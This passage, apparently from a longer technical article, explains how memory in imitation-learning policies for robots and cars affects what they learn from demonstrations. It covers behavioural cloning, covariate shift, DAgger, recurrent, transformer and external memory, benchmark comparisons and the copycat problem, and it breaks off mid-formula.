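# How memory in agent policies changes what they learn from demonstrations

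## Learning from demonstrations with and without memory

Imitation learning trains an agent, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car or a program that plays a video game, from recordings of a demonstrator doing the task. The demonstrator, also called the expert, is often a person with a joystick but can also be a scripted controller or another trained program. Imitation learning suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. For example, most people can fold a shirt, but very few could write a formula that scores the result.

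Training produces a policy, a function that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. The designer has to choose how much of the past the policy uses. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, while a history-conditioned policy also uses earlier observations, earlier actions or both.

### Behavioural cloning

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. A demonstration is a sequence of observations and actions: o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2 and so on. As Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, the method cuts the recordings into separate pairs, shuffles them, and adjusts the policy's parameters step by step until its predictions come close to what the demonstrator did. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, "close" usually means a small squared difference. For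 a choice among a few buttons, it means a high probability on the button that the demonstrator pressed. In the probabilistic form, a memoryless policy π has this objective:

maximise Σ log π(a_t | o_t)

The sum runs over every recorded step, and π(a_t | o_t) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action a_t after the observation o_t. For a history-conditioned policy only the part behind the bar changes:

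maximise Σ log π(a_t | o_{t−k}, …, o_t)

Here k is the context length, the number of past steps that the policy can see. Some designs also condition the policy on past actions. Neither objective measures what happens when the policy acts for itself, because both use only situations that the demonstrator reached.

### What a single observation leaves out

A single photograph through a windscreen of a car twenty metres ahead looks the same whether that car is pulling away or braking hard, but a driver should respond quite differently in the two cases. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, use this example to introduce partial observability, the condition in which an observation omits part of the state of the world that matters for the task. A memoryless policy must choose the same action in both situations, or the same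 distribution over actions, and more data will not help it. A second frame from a moment earlier would help, because if the car has grown larger between the two frames, the gap is closing.

A policy can recover speed from a fraction of a second of history, but some tasks require longer memory. *Memory Without Curation* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves objects aside to dust a table and must then put them back, even though nothing in view then shows where they were.

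Sometimes a demonstrator's behaviour depends on the past even when the scene hides nothing. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) studied demonstrations in which people steered a simulated robot to open a drawer. People paused for several steps when they reached the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulled. The picture barely changes during the pause, so a memoryless policy can only learn a probability of waiting or moving. Its prediction error on a held-out demonstration jumped at the pause.

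### Four forms of memory

The simplest way to give a policy memory is to stack frames, so that it receives the last few observations together as one larger input. It retains those observations exactly but loses anything earlier. Stacking two or four frames adds little computation. Long windows are harder to use, partly because they need more data. Lazzati and colleagues point out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the history, so a fixed set of demonstrations covers a smaller fraction of them.

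A recurrent policy carries a summary forward instead. *DRAM* (2026), a proposal for robot memory, writes the general form as M_t = F(M_{t−1}, X_t), where the new memory M_t is a function of the old memory and the features X_t of the current observation. If M has a fixed size, storage does not grow with the number of steps. In principle, such a memory can hold a fact from the first second of a run until the run ends. But it has to compress what the policy has seen, so each update may overwrite something useful, and the policy must learn during training what to keep. It is also hard to check what a learned memory has retained, a drawback that *ECoMEM* (2026) attributes to several kinds of learned memory.

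Transformers, the networks behind current language models, avoid that compression. They keep past observations as a list and use an operation called attention to weigh every entry at each new decision. The full detail stays available up to the context length, but Wu and colleagues note that storage and computation per decision grow in proportion to the history. Robots accumulate observations quickly. The system in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) records four cameras at 50 steps a second, or 12,000 images a minute.

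An external store keeps selected records, such as key video frames, written notes or a list of facts, outside the main network and fetches them when needed. A few well-chosen frames can cover many minutes. *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) states that, for all methods of this kind, what the policy can use is limited by the memory budget and the choice of records. Wu and colleagues add that sparse key frames can miss the motion between them, and that a written summary drops the fine detail of touch and movement.

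Real systems mix these forms, and some fit none of them neatly. *RoboMME* (2026), a benchmark for robot memory, includes a variant that stores history in a small set of network weights and updates them while the robot works. Most robot policies, though, have no memory. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, survey robot policies built on models first trained on web images and text, and find that most use only the current time step. They explain that long histories take a lot of computation to process, and that policies trained on them can come to depend on cues that do not cause the correct action.

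### Past actions inside past observations

The most important of those cues is the demonstrator's own previous action. Leaving it out of the input does not remove it, because successive observations can reveal it. If the gripper is a centimetre further left in the latest frame than in the one before, the last command was almost certainly "move left". Two frames from a car show whether it is moving, and so whether the driver was pressing the throttle. Wen and colleagues point out that a network that receives the last two observations can often recover the action between them. A network with a recurrent state or a transformer context can do the same.

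Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe two ways a policy's past action can influence its next one. The influence is direct if the designer includes past actions in the policy's input, and indirect because past actions change the world that the policy then observes. Even when past actions are removed from the input, the indirect influence remains, and a policy can use it to learn to repeat its previous action. Wen and colleagues named this repetition the copycat problem.

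### Low error on recordings, failure in use

The usual check on a trained model is its held-out error, the error on examples kept out of training. In most machine learning, this predicts later performance fairly well because later examples come from the same source as the training examples. In imitation learning they don't, because the policy, rather than the demonstrator, chooses the actions during a rollout, and each action helps determine the next observation. A small mistake leads to a slightly unfamiliar situation, where another mistake is more likely. The resulting gap between training inputs and rollout inputs is called covariate shift.

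*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed in two video games that a cloned policy can fail to recover from mistakes when its demonstrations don't show how. In a kart race, more laps from a human driver did not reduce the policy's falls off the track. The laps were all much alike, so the policy learned little from them about recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of how to get out. This happened even though the policy had a memory, with the last four images and the last six actions in its input. The experiment did not test whether the memory made things worse.

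The same paper gives the standard worst-case bounds. Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the policy departs from what the demonstrator would do. Let ε be the policy's error rate on states that the demonstrator visits. The expected total cost of a policy trained by behavioural cloning can exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the policy can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and that mistake can raise the cost of every step that follows.

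With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. A run of 100 steps cannot have a total cost above 100, so this worst-case bound guarantees nothing for a policy that is right 99% of the time on the recordings. In a less extreme case, if the policy errs with probability 0.01 at each step while it is on the demonstrator's path and never recovers after its first error, it will be wrong on about 37 of the 100 steps on average, compared with one in 100 on the recordings.

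The better bound is uTε, where ε is the error rate on states that the *learner* visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When the cost is the number of disagreements, u is 1, and the same numbers give 100 × 0.01 = 1. When one mistake cannot be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100.

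### Labels for the learner's own states

To get a low error on the states the learner reaches, someone has to label those states with the right actions. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy by ordinary cloning, then runs that policy and records the states it reaches, including those that result from its mistakes. The demonstrator labels each state with the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labelled states to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the demonstrator may also take control at random steps, so that a poor first policy does not keep reaching states that a better one would never visit.

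In the kart game, DAgger collected one lap per round, and after 15 rounds the policy no longer fell off the track. In Mario, the best variant travelled about 3,030 units on average through stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, much farther than the cloned policy. DAgger has a further advantage for a policy with memory, because the new data contain the learner's own histories, including those in which the last action was wrong and the correct label is a different action.

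The labels are hard to collect because a person has to supply precise controls for a machine that is not responding to them, which Spencer and colleagues consider impractical in many settings. An easier method is to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data include recoveries from the disturbances. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues from theory that, for continuous control, such noise can remove the need to query the demonstrator repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues object that in delicate work, such as prying the lid off a small cup, the noise can ruin the demonstration.

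Later theory has also qualified the T² result. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic objective given above. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the family of policies being trained includes the demonstrator's policy, the performance gap between the clone and the demonstrator grows only linearly with T. In that setting, interactive labels do not improve the general bound without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen with longer runs after they put rewards on a common scale.

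That condition matters because a memoryless policy cannot reproduce a demonstrator who uses the past. On this theory, memory should help by making it possible for the policy to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

### Action chunks and diffusion policies

An action chunk is a sequence of future actions that a policy predicts at once. In the current form, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in robotics, the policy observes once, outputs the next k actions, and carries out some or all of them before deciding again. Errors then have fewer decision points at which to build up, and a demonstrator's pause can fall within one chunk, in which case the policy needs no memory to time it. Lazzati and colleagues report that nearly every large robot training effort since has used chunks. In their tests on 90 simulated tasks, chunks raised the average success rate from 68.9% to 89.2%.

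A diffusion policy produces actions by removing noise. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) add random noise to demonstrated action sequences and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and recent observations. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise over several rounds until a usable sequence remains. This helps when a situation has more than one good action. A robot that must get round a block can go left or right, but averaging the two paths would send it straight into the block. A diffusion policy goes to one side or the other depending on the noise it starts from. The technique changes only how the policy produces actions, and it works with a short or long observation history.

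### More information, worse policies

Wen and colleagues list several earlier studies in which policies given a single frame performed best. With longer histories, the policies predicted held-out demonstrations better, which rules out overfitting in the ordinary sense, but earned less reward when they acted. This is surprising because a policy that receives ten frames has all the information that a one-frame policy has, and could in principle learn to ignore the other nine frames. At worst, the extra frames should only increase the computation and data needed.

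Larger, more recent networks still have this problem. *BPP* (2026), a study of long histories in robot learning, finds that history-conditioned policies often fail even on simple tasks. Lazzati and colleagues call the performance of such policies "typically very poor" and suspect a shortage of data, and *Workspace Models* (2026) describes simply using all past observations as infeasible with the amount of robot data usually available. Others blame causal confusion or covariate shift. Designers can't simply leave memory out, since the robot at the dusty table needs it to put the objects back. Wu and colleagues improved success on three such real-world tasks by 50% over a memoryless policy, but they first trained the memory separately to reconstruct the past, because they expected it to learn shortcuts if trained only on the demonstrator's actions.

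## Behaviour that needs memory, and how forms of memory compare

In temporally extended behaviour, the correct next step depends on events that the current observation no longer shows. A policy with memory can copy this behaviour if its memory keeps the right information for long enough, and which information it needs varies a great deal between tasks.

### What a history can supply

Estimating velocity, such as that of the car ahead, requires the least history, but the policy has to see that history in fine detail because speed shows only as a small difference between two frames.

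A policy needs a longer memory to keep track of objects that have dropped out of sight. In one task from *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to fetch an object that a person put in one of four drawers, without opening a wrong drawer first. In another, the robot cleans a kitchen and has to know what stage it has reached, such as whether it has already put soap on the dishes. A third task needs a sense of elapsed time, because a grilled cheese sandwich has to cook for between 30 seconds and three minutes on each side. A policy may also have to remember a count for many minutes, although the count takes up almost no space.

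A history can also show which strategy a demonstrator has committed to. One task in *RoboMME* begins with a video of an arm moving a cube by lifting it, pushing it or hooking it with a stick, and the robot then has to move its own cube in the same way. Within a single run, a person who has started round the left of an obstacle normally continues left, but a memoryless policy chooses again at every step and may change sides halfway. Memory also helps a robot adjust after a failure. A robot that has just closed its gripper above a chopstick and missed should reach lower the next time, but if the picture looks the same as before the attempt, a memoryless policy will choose its action in the same way as before.

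### Two scoops of coffee

Suppose every demonstrator adds two scoops of coffee beans to a grinder and then stops, and the scene looks the same after each scoop. Each recording then contains the same picture twice, once with the action "add another" and once with the action "stop". A memoryless clone can only learn how often each action follows that picture, so it learns to stop with probability q = 1/2. To add exactly two scoops, it has to carry on after the first and stop after the second:

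P(exactly two) = (1 − q) × q = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Half of its runs end after one scoop, and a quarter continue to three or more. The average is still two, so measuring the average amount of coffee over many runs would not reveal the problem.

No other value of q does better, because q(1 − q) is largest at q = 1/2, where its slope, 1 − 2q, is zero. More demonstrations only bring the clone's estimate closer to 1/2. A clone that always takes the likelier action does worse, since it either stops after one scoop every time or never stops. A policy with one bit of memory can count the scoops, so it can stop with probability 0 after the first and probability 1 after the second, and succeed every time.

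The chance of stopping at the right number by luck falls as the number grows. For n scoops, the best stopping probability is 1/n, which gives a success rate of 4/27 (about 15%) for three scoops and about 4% for ten.

Torne and colleagues ran nearly this task on a real robot, and their memoryless policy succeeded 50% of the time. They attributed this to chance, which would fit if the policy had to guess only once between two equally likely options. With two such guesses, the highest expected success rate is 25%. The camera images may have held some clue to the count, such as the level of the beans, or the policy may have been lucky. They ran ten trials per task, and a policy with a true success rate of 25% would succeed in at least five of ten trials about 8% of the time. On the four-drawer task, the memoryless policy succeeded 25% of the time, as expected from guessing.

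### A recurrent network on human demonstrations

Memory can also help when demonstrators, like the people pausing at the drawer handle, base their actions on more than the current scene. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, a study usually called robomimic after its software. They compared six learning methods, including plain behavioural cloning and cloning with a recurrent network.

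The five simulated tasks were lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can between bins (Can), fitting a square nut over a rod (Square), passing a hammer between two arms (Transport), and assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it (Tool Hang). Skilled operators supplied one set of demonstrations, and six operators of mixed ability supplied another for every task except Tool Hang. The policies received either the exact positions of the objects or camera images. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the memoryless clone first and the recurrent one second.

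| Task | Skilled, positions | Skilled, images | Mixed, positions | Mixed, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Can | 95.3 → 100 | 97.3 → 98.0 | 86.0 → 100 | 85.3 → 96.0 |
| Square | 78.7 → 84.0 | 62.0 → 82.0 | 52.7 → 78.0 | 46.0 → 76.7 |
| Transport | 17.3 → 71.3 | 55.3 → 72.0 | 11.3 → 65.3 | 18.7 → 42.0 |
| Tool Hang | 29.3 → 19.3 | 20.0 → 67.3 | – | – |

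Memory offered no gain on Lift. On the longer Transport task, recurrence roughly quadrupled the success rate of policies that received exact positions from skilled demonstrations. On Tool Hang, memory lowered the success rate by ten points when the policy received exact positions but raised it by 47 points when the policy received images, so whether memory helps evidently depends on more than the task.

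Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that people's actions depend on the control device, their own past actions and the course of the run so far, as well as the current observation. Their operators steered the robot arms with smartphones while watching a video stream, some from thousands of miles away, so they may often have been reacting to a slightly old image. When the demonstrations came from programs trained by trial and error, recurrence added only five points on Lift and four on Can. These small gains fit the explanation, but two easy tasks are weak evidence for it.

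Differences in style between operators probably matter too. On Square, the memoryless clone scored 58.7% with 100 demonstrations from the two best operators. Adding 100 from the two worst lowered its score to 46.7% but raised the recurrent policy's from 66.0% to 73.3%. A policy with memory of the last few moves may be able to tell a slow, hesitant style from a fluent one and continue in the same style, whereas a memoryless policy has to blend the two. The study did not test this explanation directly.

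The recurrent state in these experiments reset after a fixed number of steps, equal to the length of the training sequences, so the network could not have counted scoops over a long run. More information about motion did not always help. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the gripper's velocity, or the positions and velocities of the joints, to the inputs of recurrent policies that already had exact object positions, the success rate fell by 49% to 88% relative to its former value. They suspect that the policies overfit to inputs the tasks did not need.

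The success rates in the table are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers ran many saved versions of each policy and reported the best result. Choosing the version with the lowest held-out error instead gave success rates 10% to 100% lower.

### Sixteen tasks and one pretrained policy

*RoboMME* compares kinds of memory inside a single large policy, π0.5, a vision-language-action model that produces robot actions from camera images and an instruction in words. The sixteen simulated tabletop tasks fall into four groups: counting, keeping track of hidden objects, recalling which object an earlier cue picked out, and copying a motion from a video. A scripted planner supplied 100 demonstrations of each task, with small disturbances and recoveries mixed in. Every form of memory had the same budget of 512 tokens (the units of a transformer's input), as many as the current images take up.

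The first form of memory is a list of written subgoals. A second model looks at the current image and this list, then writes the next subgoal, sometimes with the image coordinates of the object to pick up. The second form keeps visual features from past frames, either by sampling frames evenly over the run so far or by keeping only the patches of each image that changed. The third is a recurrent state. The benchmark also includes MemER, an earlier system that stores selected key frames and writes subgoals from them.

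The table gives success rates in per cent for the best version of each kind and for a few of the tasks.

| Memory | All 16 tasks | Pick n times | Swing n times | Stop a moving cube | Find a covered cube | Retrace a pattern | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 42.9 | 35.6 | 6.7 | 20.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Recurrent | 22.4 | 63.8 | 41.3 | 4.0 | 31.8 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Written subgoals with coordinates | 32.7 | 92.7 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
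| Key frames and subgoals (MemER) | 42.4 | 79.3 | 59.3 | 0.0 | 81.3 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Evenly sampled frames | 44.5 | 87.3 | 92.0 | 42.0 | 32.7 | 53.6 | 7.6 |
| Perfect subgoals from the simulator | 84.1 | 100 | 100 | 49.7 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 15.6 |

Sampled frames and written subgoals have almost opposite strengths. Frames suit motion and timing, which words describe badly. Written subgoals with coordinates suit the covered-cube task, where the robot needs only one fact from a video. Written subgoals scored 7.3% on swinging a cube back and forth a set number of times, even though this seems to be a counting task that words should handle well. With perfect subgoals the score was 100%, so the low score was due to the model that wrote the subgoals, not to the use of language.

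The bottom row also helps explain why memory sometimes fails to help. Inserting a peg is hard for the arm itself, and even perfect subgoals raised success only to 15.6%. In another task, the robot sees a video of a cube moving to several targets and must place its own cube on, say, the second one. The memoryless policy scored 25.8%, and no learned memory got above 36%. Perfect subgoals gave 100%, so the arm could do the task, but none of the learned memories retained the order of the targets well enough.

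How memory connects to the policy matters nearly as much as what the memory holds. The same sampled frames gave 30.7% when the policy received them as extra input alongside the current images, 36.3% when they went through a separate network branch, and 44.5% when they only rescaled signals inside the part of the network that produces actions. *RoboMME* attributes the difference to how much each connection disturbs what π0.5 learned in pretraining. Adding a written record of the policy's past actions to the instruction gave 19.7%, hardly better than no memory.

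A smaller test on a real robot arm, with 350 demonstrations of four similar tasks, gave the same ranking. The policy without memory succeeded in 4 of 40 trials, the one with written subgoals in 19, and the one with sampled frames in 25. Written subgoals did better on the counting task (9 successes in 10 trials, against 6 for frames), while frames did better on drawing a pattern (8 against 2).

### Recent video and long-term notes

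If frames suit recent motion and words suit old facts, a policy could use both. This is the design of MEM, which Torne and colleagues built into π0.6, a successor to π0.5. A low-level policy chooses the actions from recent video and a short instruction such as "pick up the bowl". A high-level policy writes that instruction, and also rewrites a running summary of the task in plain language. In symbols:

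low level: π(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | o_{t−K}, …, o_t, l_{t+1}, g)

high level: π(l_{t+1}, m_{t+1} | o_t, m_t, g)

Here g is the overall goal, l the current instruction, m the written summary, K the number of past frames and H the length of the action chunk.

MEM's video encoder has to be fast because the robot can't wait long for its next action. A standard image encoder divides an image into n patches and compares every patch with every other. Comparing all patches across K frames this way would take on the order of n²K² operations. MEM compares patches within each frame and, in every fourth layer, also compares each patch with the same patch in earlier frames, which takes on the order of Kn² + nK² operations. With 256 patches per frame and six frames, that is about a sixth as many. The encoder then drops the patches from earlier frames, so the main network receives no more input than it would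 without memory. Pretraining used six frames at one-second intervals, and later training extended this to as many as 18 frames covering 54 seconds.

For the written part of the memory, a language model read a list of the steps in each training run and which of them had succeeded, then summarised what still mattered. If the robot had put three bowls of different colours in the same cupboard, for example, the summary called them just "three bowls". The high-level policy learned to write such summaries itself.

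Besides saving space, this shortening keeps the memory closer to what appeared in training. When Torne and colleagues instead kept every past instruction in a plain list, the policy did much worse. In the demonstrations, "pick up bowl" nearly always appears once, because people seldom fail. If the robot misses the bowl three times, the list repeats the instruction in a way that never appeared in training, which is covariate shift in the memory itself. The learned summary doesn't change until the robot has the bowl, so failed attempts don't produce an unfamiliar memory.

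On two long jobs, fetching the ingredients for a recipe and cleaning a kitchen, the memoryless π0.6 struggled, and the policy needed both parts of the memory, video and notes, to do well. Without the video, it sometimes kept washing the same plate indefinitely. Without the notes, it lost track of the recipe and left doors open. On shorter memory tasks, Torne and colleagues compared the video encoder with two alternatives that need less computation. Averaging all past frames into a single token worked for simple facts but not for remembering where several mugs had stood. A record of the robot's own joint positions helped only when the robot had to remember something about itself, and not when it had to remember what was in a drawer.

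They also tested whether memory helps a robot learn from failure. In one task, the robot had to pick up a chopstick from a table lower than any in training. In another, it had to open a fridge without knowing which side the hinge was on. They collected human corrections made after failed attempts and used them to train both the policy with memory and the memoryless one. The policy with memory had the failed attempt before each correction in its input, and it learned to change its approach far more often than the memoryless policy, which tended to repeat the same failure.

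On dexterous tasks that need no memory, such as folding laundry and assembling a cardboard box, the policy with memory matched the memoryless π0.6. That is a good result because memory has often made policies worse, a risk that Physical Intelligence, which developed the system, acknowledges. Torne and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of their pretraining data, which included runs of uneven quality and speed as well as internet video. A version that gained its video memory only in the last stage of training was much worse at using the past. This supports pretraining with memory, but it doesn't show that the variety of the data prevented the policy from learning shortcuts.

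### Tracking points on objects

A policy may not need past images if it receives a record of how the objects have moved. *History-Aware Visuomotor Policy Learning via Point Tracking* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tracks five points on each object that matters to the task, in three dimensions, from the start of the run. A small network compresses each track, however long, into one token, then merges the tokens for each object. The policy receives the merged tokens alongside its current observation, so the history can cover the whole run with little extra computation in the policy itself.

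Chen and colleagues added point tracks to three existing policies: ACT (the action-chunk policy of Zhao and colleagues), a diffusion policy, and RISE, which works from three-dimensional point clouds. They trained on 50 demonstrations per task and ran 20 trials on a real arm. In a task that requires three scoops, the memoryless versions succeeded in 5%, 5% and 15% of trials. A memoryless policy can succeed in at most about 15% of trials in the idealised version of this task, so these scores are roughly as expected. With point tracks, the scores rose to 95%, 80% and 90%. Two diffusion policies with windows of 16 observations scored 10% and 0%, because the early scoops had already left the window.

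Success rates depend on both choosing the right action and carrying it out, so Chen and colleagues also measured how often a policy chose the right next step. Memory raised this rate to more than 90% on nearly every task but did not improve the arm's grasping. On a task called One-Move, ACT with point tracks made the right decision every time but succeeded in only 35% of trials. RISE, which grasps more accurately, succeeded in 95% with the same memory.

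Tracking the robot's own gripper as well as the objects lowered success from 90% to 55% on the three-scoop task and from 90% to 60% on an object-swapping task, though decision accuracy barely changed. When a grasp failed, the policy often carried on as if it had succeeded. Chen and colleagues think the policy relied on the gripper's motion and neglected what the camera showed. Object tracks don't cause this error, because an object doesn't move when the gripper misses it.

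The tracker is slow, and running it in step with the policy allowed less than one decision a second. Running it separately allowed more than five, but the tracks then lagged behind events, and the policy's success on the harder swapping task fell from 80% to zero. Randomly deleting the latest part of the tracks during training brought success back to 80%. The memory was useful only when its contents in training resembled those in use, as with the list of instructions in MEM.

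### A store in every layer

ELMUR, by Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2026), in *ELMUR*, gives a transformer a small store that it learns to read and write. The model handles a run in segments of L steps. Each layer has M memory slots, reads them while it processes a segment, and writes to one of them afterwards. It fills empty slots first. Once all are full, it picks the slot that has gone longest without an update and blends old and new content:

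m_new = λ × (new content) + (1 − λ) × m_old

Each segment of L steps rewrites one of the M slots in turn and leaves the others unchanged, unlike an update to a recurrent state. Each rewrite keeps a fraction 1 − λ of the slot's old content, so after k rewrites, or about k × M × L steps, the original content has weight (1 − λ)^k. With λ = 1/2, 16 slots and segments of 20 steps, this weight halves every 320 steps.

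The simplest test is a T-shaped maze. The policy sees a cue at the start, walks down a long corridor and must turn the way the cue indicated. Cherepanov and colleagues trained ELMUR on three segments of ten steps each, and it then turned correctly every time in corridors of up to a million steps. The policy has only one bit to remember, though, and nothing along the way competes with it.

Results on simulated robot tasks are more mixed. In one task, the robot sees a coloured cube and later has to pick that colour from a set. With three colours, ELMUR succeeded 89% of the time, against 27% for a memoryless clone and 65% for RATE, an earlier transformer with memory. With five colours it scored 19%, no better than the 20% expected from guessing, and with nine it scored 23%, against 11% for guessing. Cherepanov and colleagues nevertheless describe its performance as stable as distractors increase.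 On a task in which the robot must move an object and then take it back, ELMUR scored 78% and the memoryless clone 33%. Over the whole suite, ELMUR came first on 21 of 23 tasks.

A third benchmark, POPGym, has 48 small puzzles and control problems that hide part of the state. Scores are summed returns, so higher is better.

| Policy | 33 puzzles | 15 control tasks | All 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless clone | −11.9 | 5.1 | −6.8 |
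| Recurrent clone (LSTM) | −0.2 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Transformer with a fixed window | −3.5 | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| RATE | 0.45 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| ELMUR | 1.2 | 9.2 | 10.4 |

The control tasks include balancing a pole when the policy can see positions but not velocities. A little memory helps a lot there, and more adds nothing, since all four policies with memory score about the same. On ordinary pole balancing, where the policy sees everything, the memoryless clone and the versions with memory all reached the maximum score of 500. Memory did not lower the score, but a small harm would not show up on a task that every method solves perfectly.

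The store also has to be large enough. When Cherepanov and colleagues gave ELMUR fewer slots than there were segments in the three-colour task, accuracy dropped sharply. Making all layers share one store cut success from 100% to 45%, and removing the rule for choosing which slot to overwrite cut it to 43%.

### Recurrent, transformer and external memory

The results for recurrence look contradictory. It beat memoryless cloning in nearly every comparison in robomimic, and on POPGym a plain recurrent network came within 1.4 points of ELMUR and well ahead of a transformer with a fixed window. In *RoboMME*, though, none of the six recurrent versions averaged more than 22.4%. The most likely reason is that the POPGym policies had recurrence from the start of training, while those in *RoboMME* had shallow recurrent layers added to a model pretrained without them. *RoboMME* suggests that training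 was unstable. The recurrent versions also needed so much computer memory that they trained in batches of 16 examples instead of 64 for the same number of steps, and so on a quarter as many examples. These results are weak grounds for ruling out recurrence, but there is separate evidence against it: a recurrent policy did badly in experiments on the copycat problem, which used simulated control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

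A transformer that takes past frames directly as input has the best average in *RoboMME* and keeps the fine detail that motion and timing require. Evenly sampled frames can still miss brief events, and a policy with a window of recent frames does not always beat one without memory. On the three-colour task of Cherepanov and colleagues, the Decision Transformer, which uses a fixed window, succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 27% for a memoryless behaviour-cloning policy. The Decision Transformer also takes the reward still to come as an input, so the gap may not be due to its history alone.

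External memory does best where a task depends on a few facts from long ago. But the term covers written notes, key frames, learned slots and, more loosely, point tracks, which share little beyond being kept outside the main flow of the network, so success with one is weak evidence that another will work. They also differ in how much computation they need. *RoboMME* estimates that written subgoals with coordinates take about three times the computation of the memoryless policy and MemER nearly five times, while sampled frames add only modestly. ELMUR, a much smaller model, took less time per step than the fixed-window transformer, 6.8 milliseconds against 10.7.

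None of these studies trains recurrent, transformer and external memory from the same starting point, on the same number of examples, and tests them on the same tasks. *RoboMME* comes closest, but its recurrent versions had unequal training, and it leaves learned memory banks inside π0.5 for future work. The one memory-bank system in its results, SAM2Act+, averaged 21.4%, but it used a different underlying network and a separate motion planner, so its score can't be attributed to its memory. MEM, ELMUR and point tracking have no tasks in common.

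The source of the demonstrations differs as well. Robomimic used human demonstrations but tested no transformer or external memory store, while *RoboMME* used a scripted planner, whose demonstrations lack human pauses and habits. All of *RoboMME*'s tasks are also designed to require memory, so a policy that relies too heavily on its history could still outperform one with no history.

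## The copycat problem: repeating the previous action

Most of the tasks above require memory, so they don't show what a policy learns from its history when it has an easier option. In ordinary driving or walking, the easiest thing to learn is to repeat the demonstrator's previous action, which fits the recordings very well. Wen and colleagues were the first to systematically study the policies that result.

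### How training comes to favour copying

Demonstrators usually act smoothly. A driver may hold the throttle steady for several seconds, so a recording at ten frames a second will contain dozens of frames with almost the same action. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, using CARLA100, a set of 100 hours of driving by a scripted driver in the simulator CARLA. Each action has two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration. In 68.8% of frames, the squared change from the previous action was below 0.001, so the controls had moved by less than about 0.03. The squared change was 0.1 or more in only 9% of frames.

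A network that infers the previous action from recent frames can repeat it with low error on most frames. To do better, it has to detect what made the demonstrator change action, which may be a few pixels of a traffic light in a large image. It can learn this only from the frames where the action changes, which contribute a small part of the total error.

In a rollout, the previous action is the policy's own. If the car is standing still, its recent frames all look alike, so the policy infers that it has been braking and brakes again. The next frame then looks the same, and the policy keeps braking without responding to the road.

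Wen and colleagues proposed that the copycat problem arises when successive demonstrated actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observation history. A policy that sees only a single frame of joint positions can't easily recover past actions, because one position doesn't show how the joint is moving.

### A traffic light in a hundred frames

Suppose a car waits at a red light for the first 50 frames of a 100-frame recording and drives for the other 50. Braking counts as 0 and throttle as 1, and the driver was already braking before the recording began. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only on frame 51, when the light has turned green and the driver sets off. It is right on 99% of frames and has a mean squared error of 0.01.

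Another policy ignores the past and relies on the light, which it identifies correctly in about 97% of frames. Its error is therefore about 0.03, three times that of the policy that copies the previous action, so behavioural cloning selects the copying policy.

When each policy drives the car itself, starting with the brake on, the ranking reverses. The copying policy brakes on every frame because it braked on the previous one, so the car never moves. The policy that reads the light sets off on the first green frame with probability 0.97. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it is still waiting after two green frames is 0.03 × 0.03, or about one in a thousand. It will touch the throttle once or twice during the red light, which is a real fault, but it gets through the junction.

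A policy trained with the logarithmic objective outputs probabilities, and copying gets a lower loss there too. If the copying policy gives 99% to the previous action, its average loss is 0.056. The policy that misreads the light on 3% of frames minimises its loss by giving 97% to the action that matches its reading, and its average loss is then 0.135. If the copying policy samples its actions, it eventually releases the brake, but the chance is 1% on each frame whatever the colour of the light, so it has about a 40% chance of setting off during the 50 red frames.

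Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, put the comparison in general terms. Let ε be the fraction of frames on which the demonstrator's action changes in a way that past actions don't predict, and suppose that copying has an error of 1 on those frames and 0 on the rest. Training prefers copying to the policy that would earn the most reward if

error of the highest-reward policy on the demonstrations > ε

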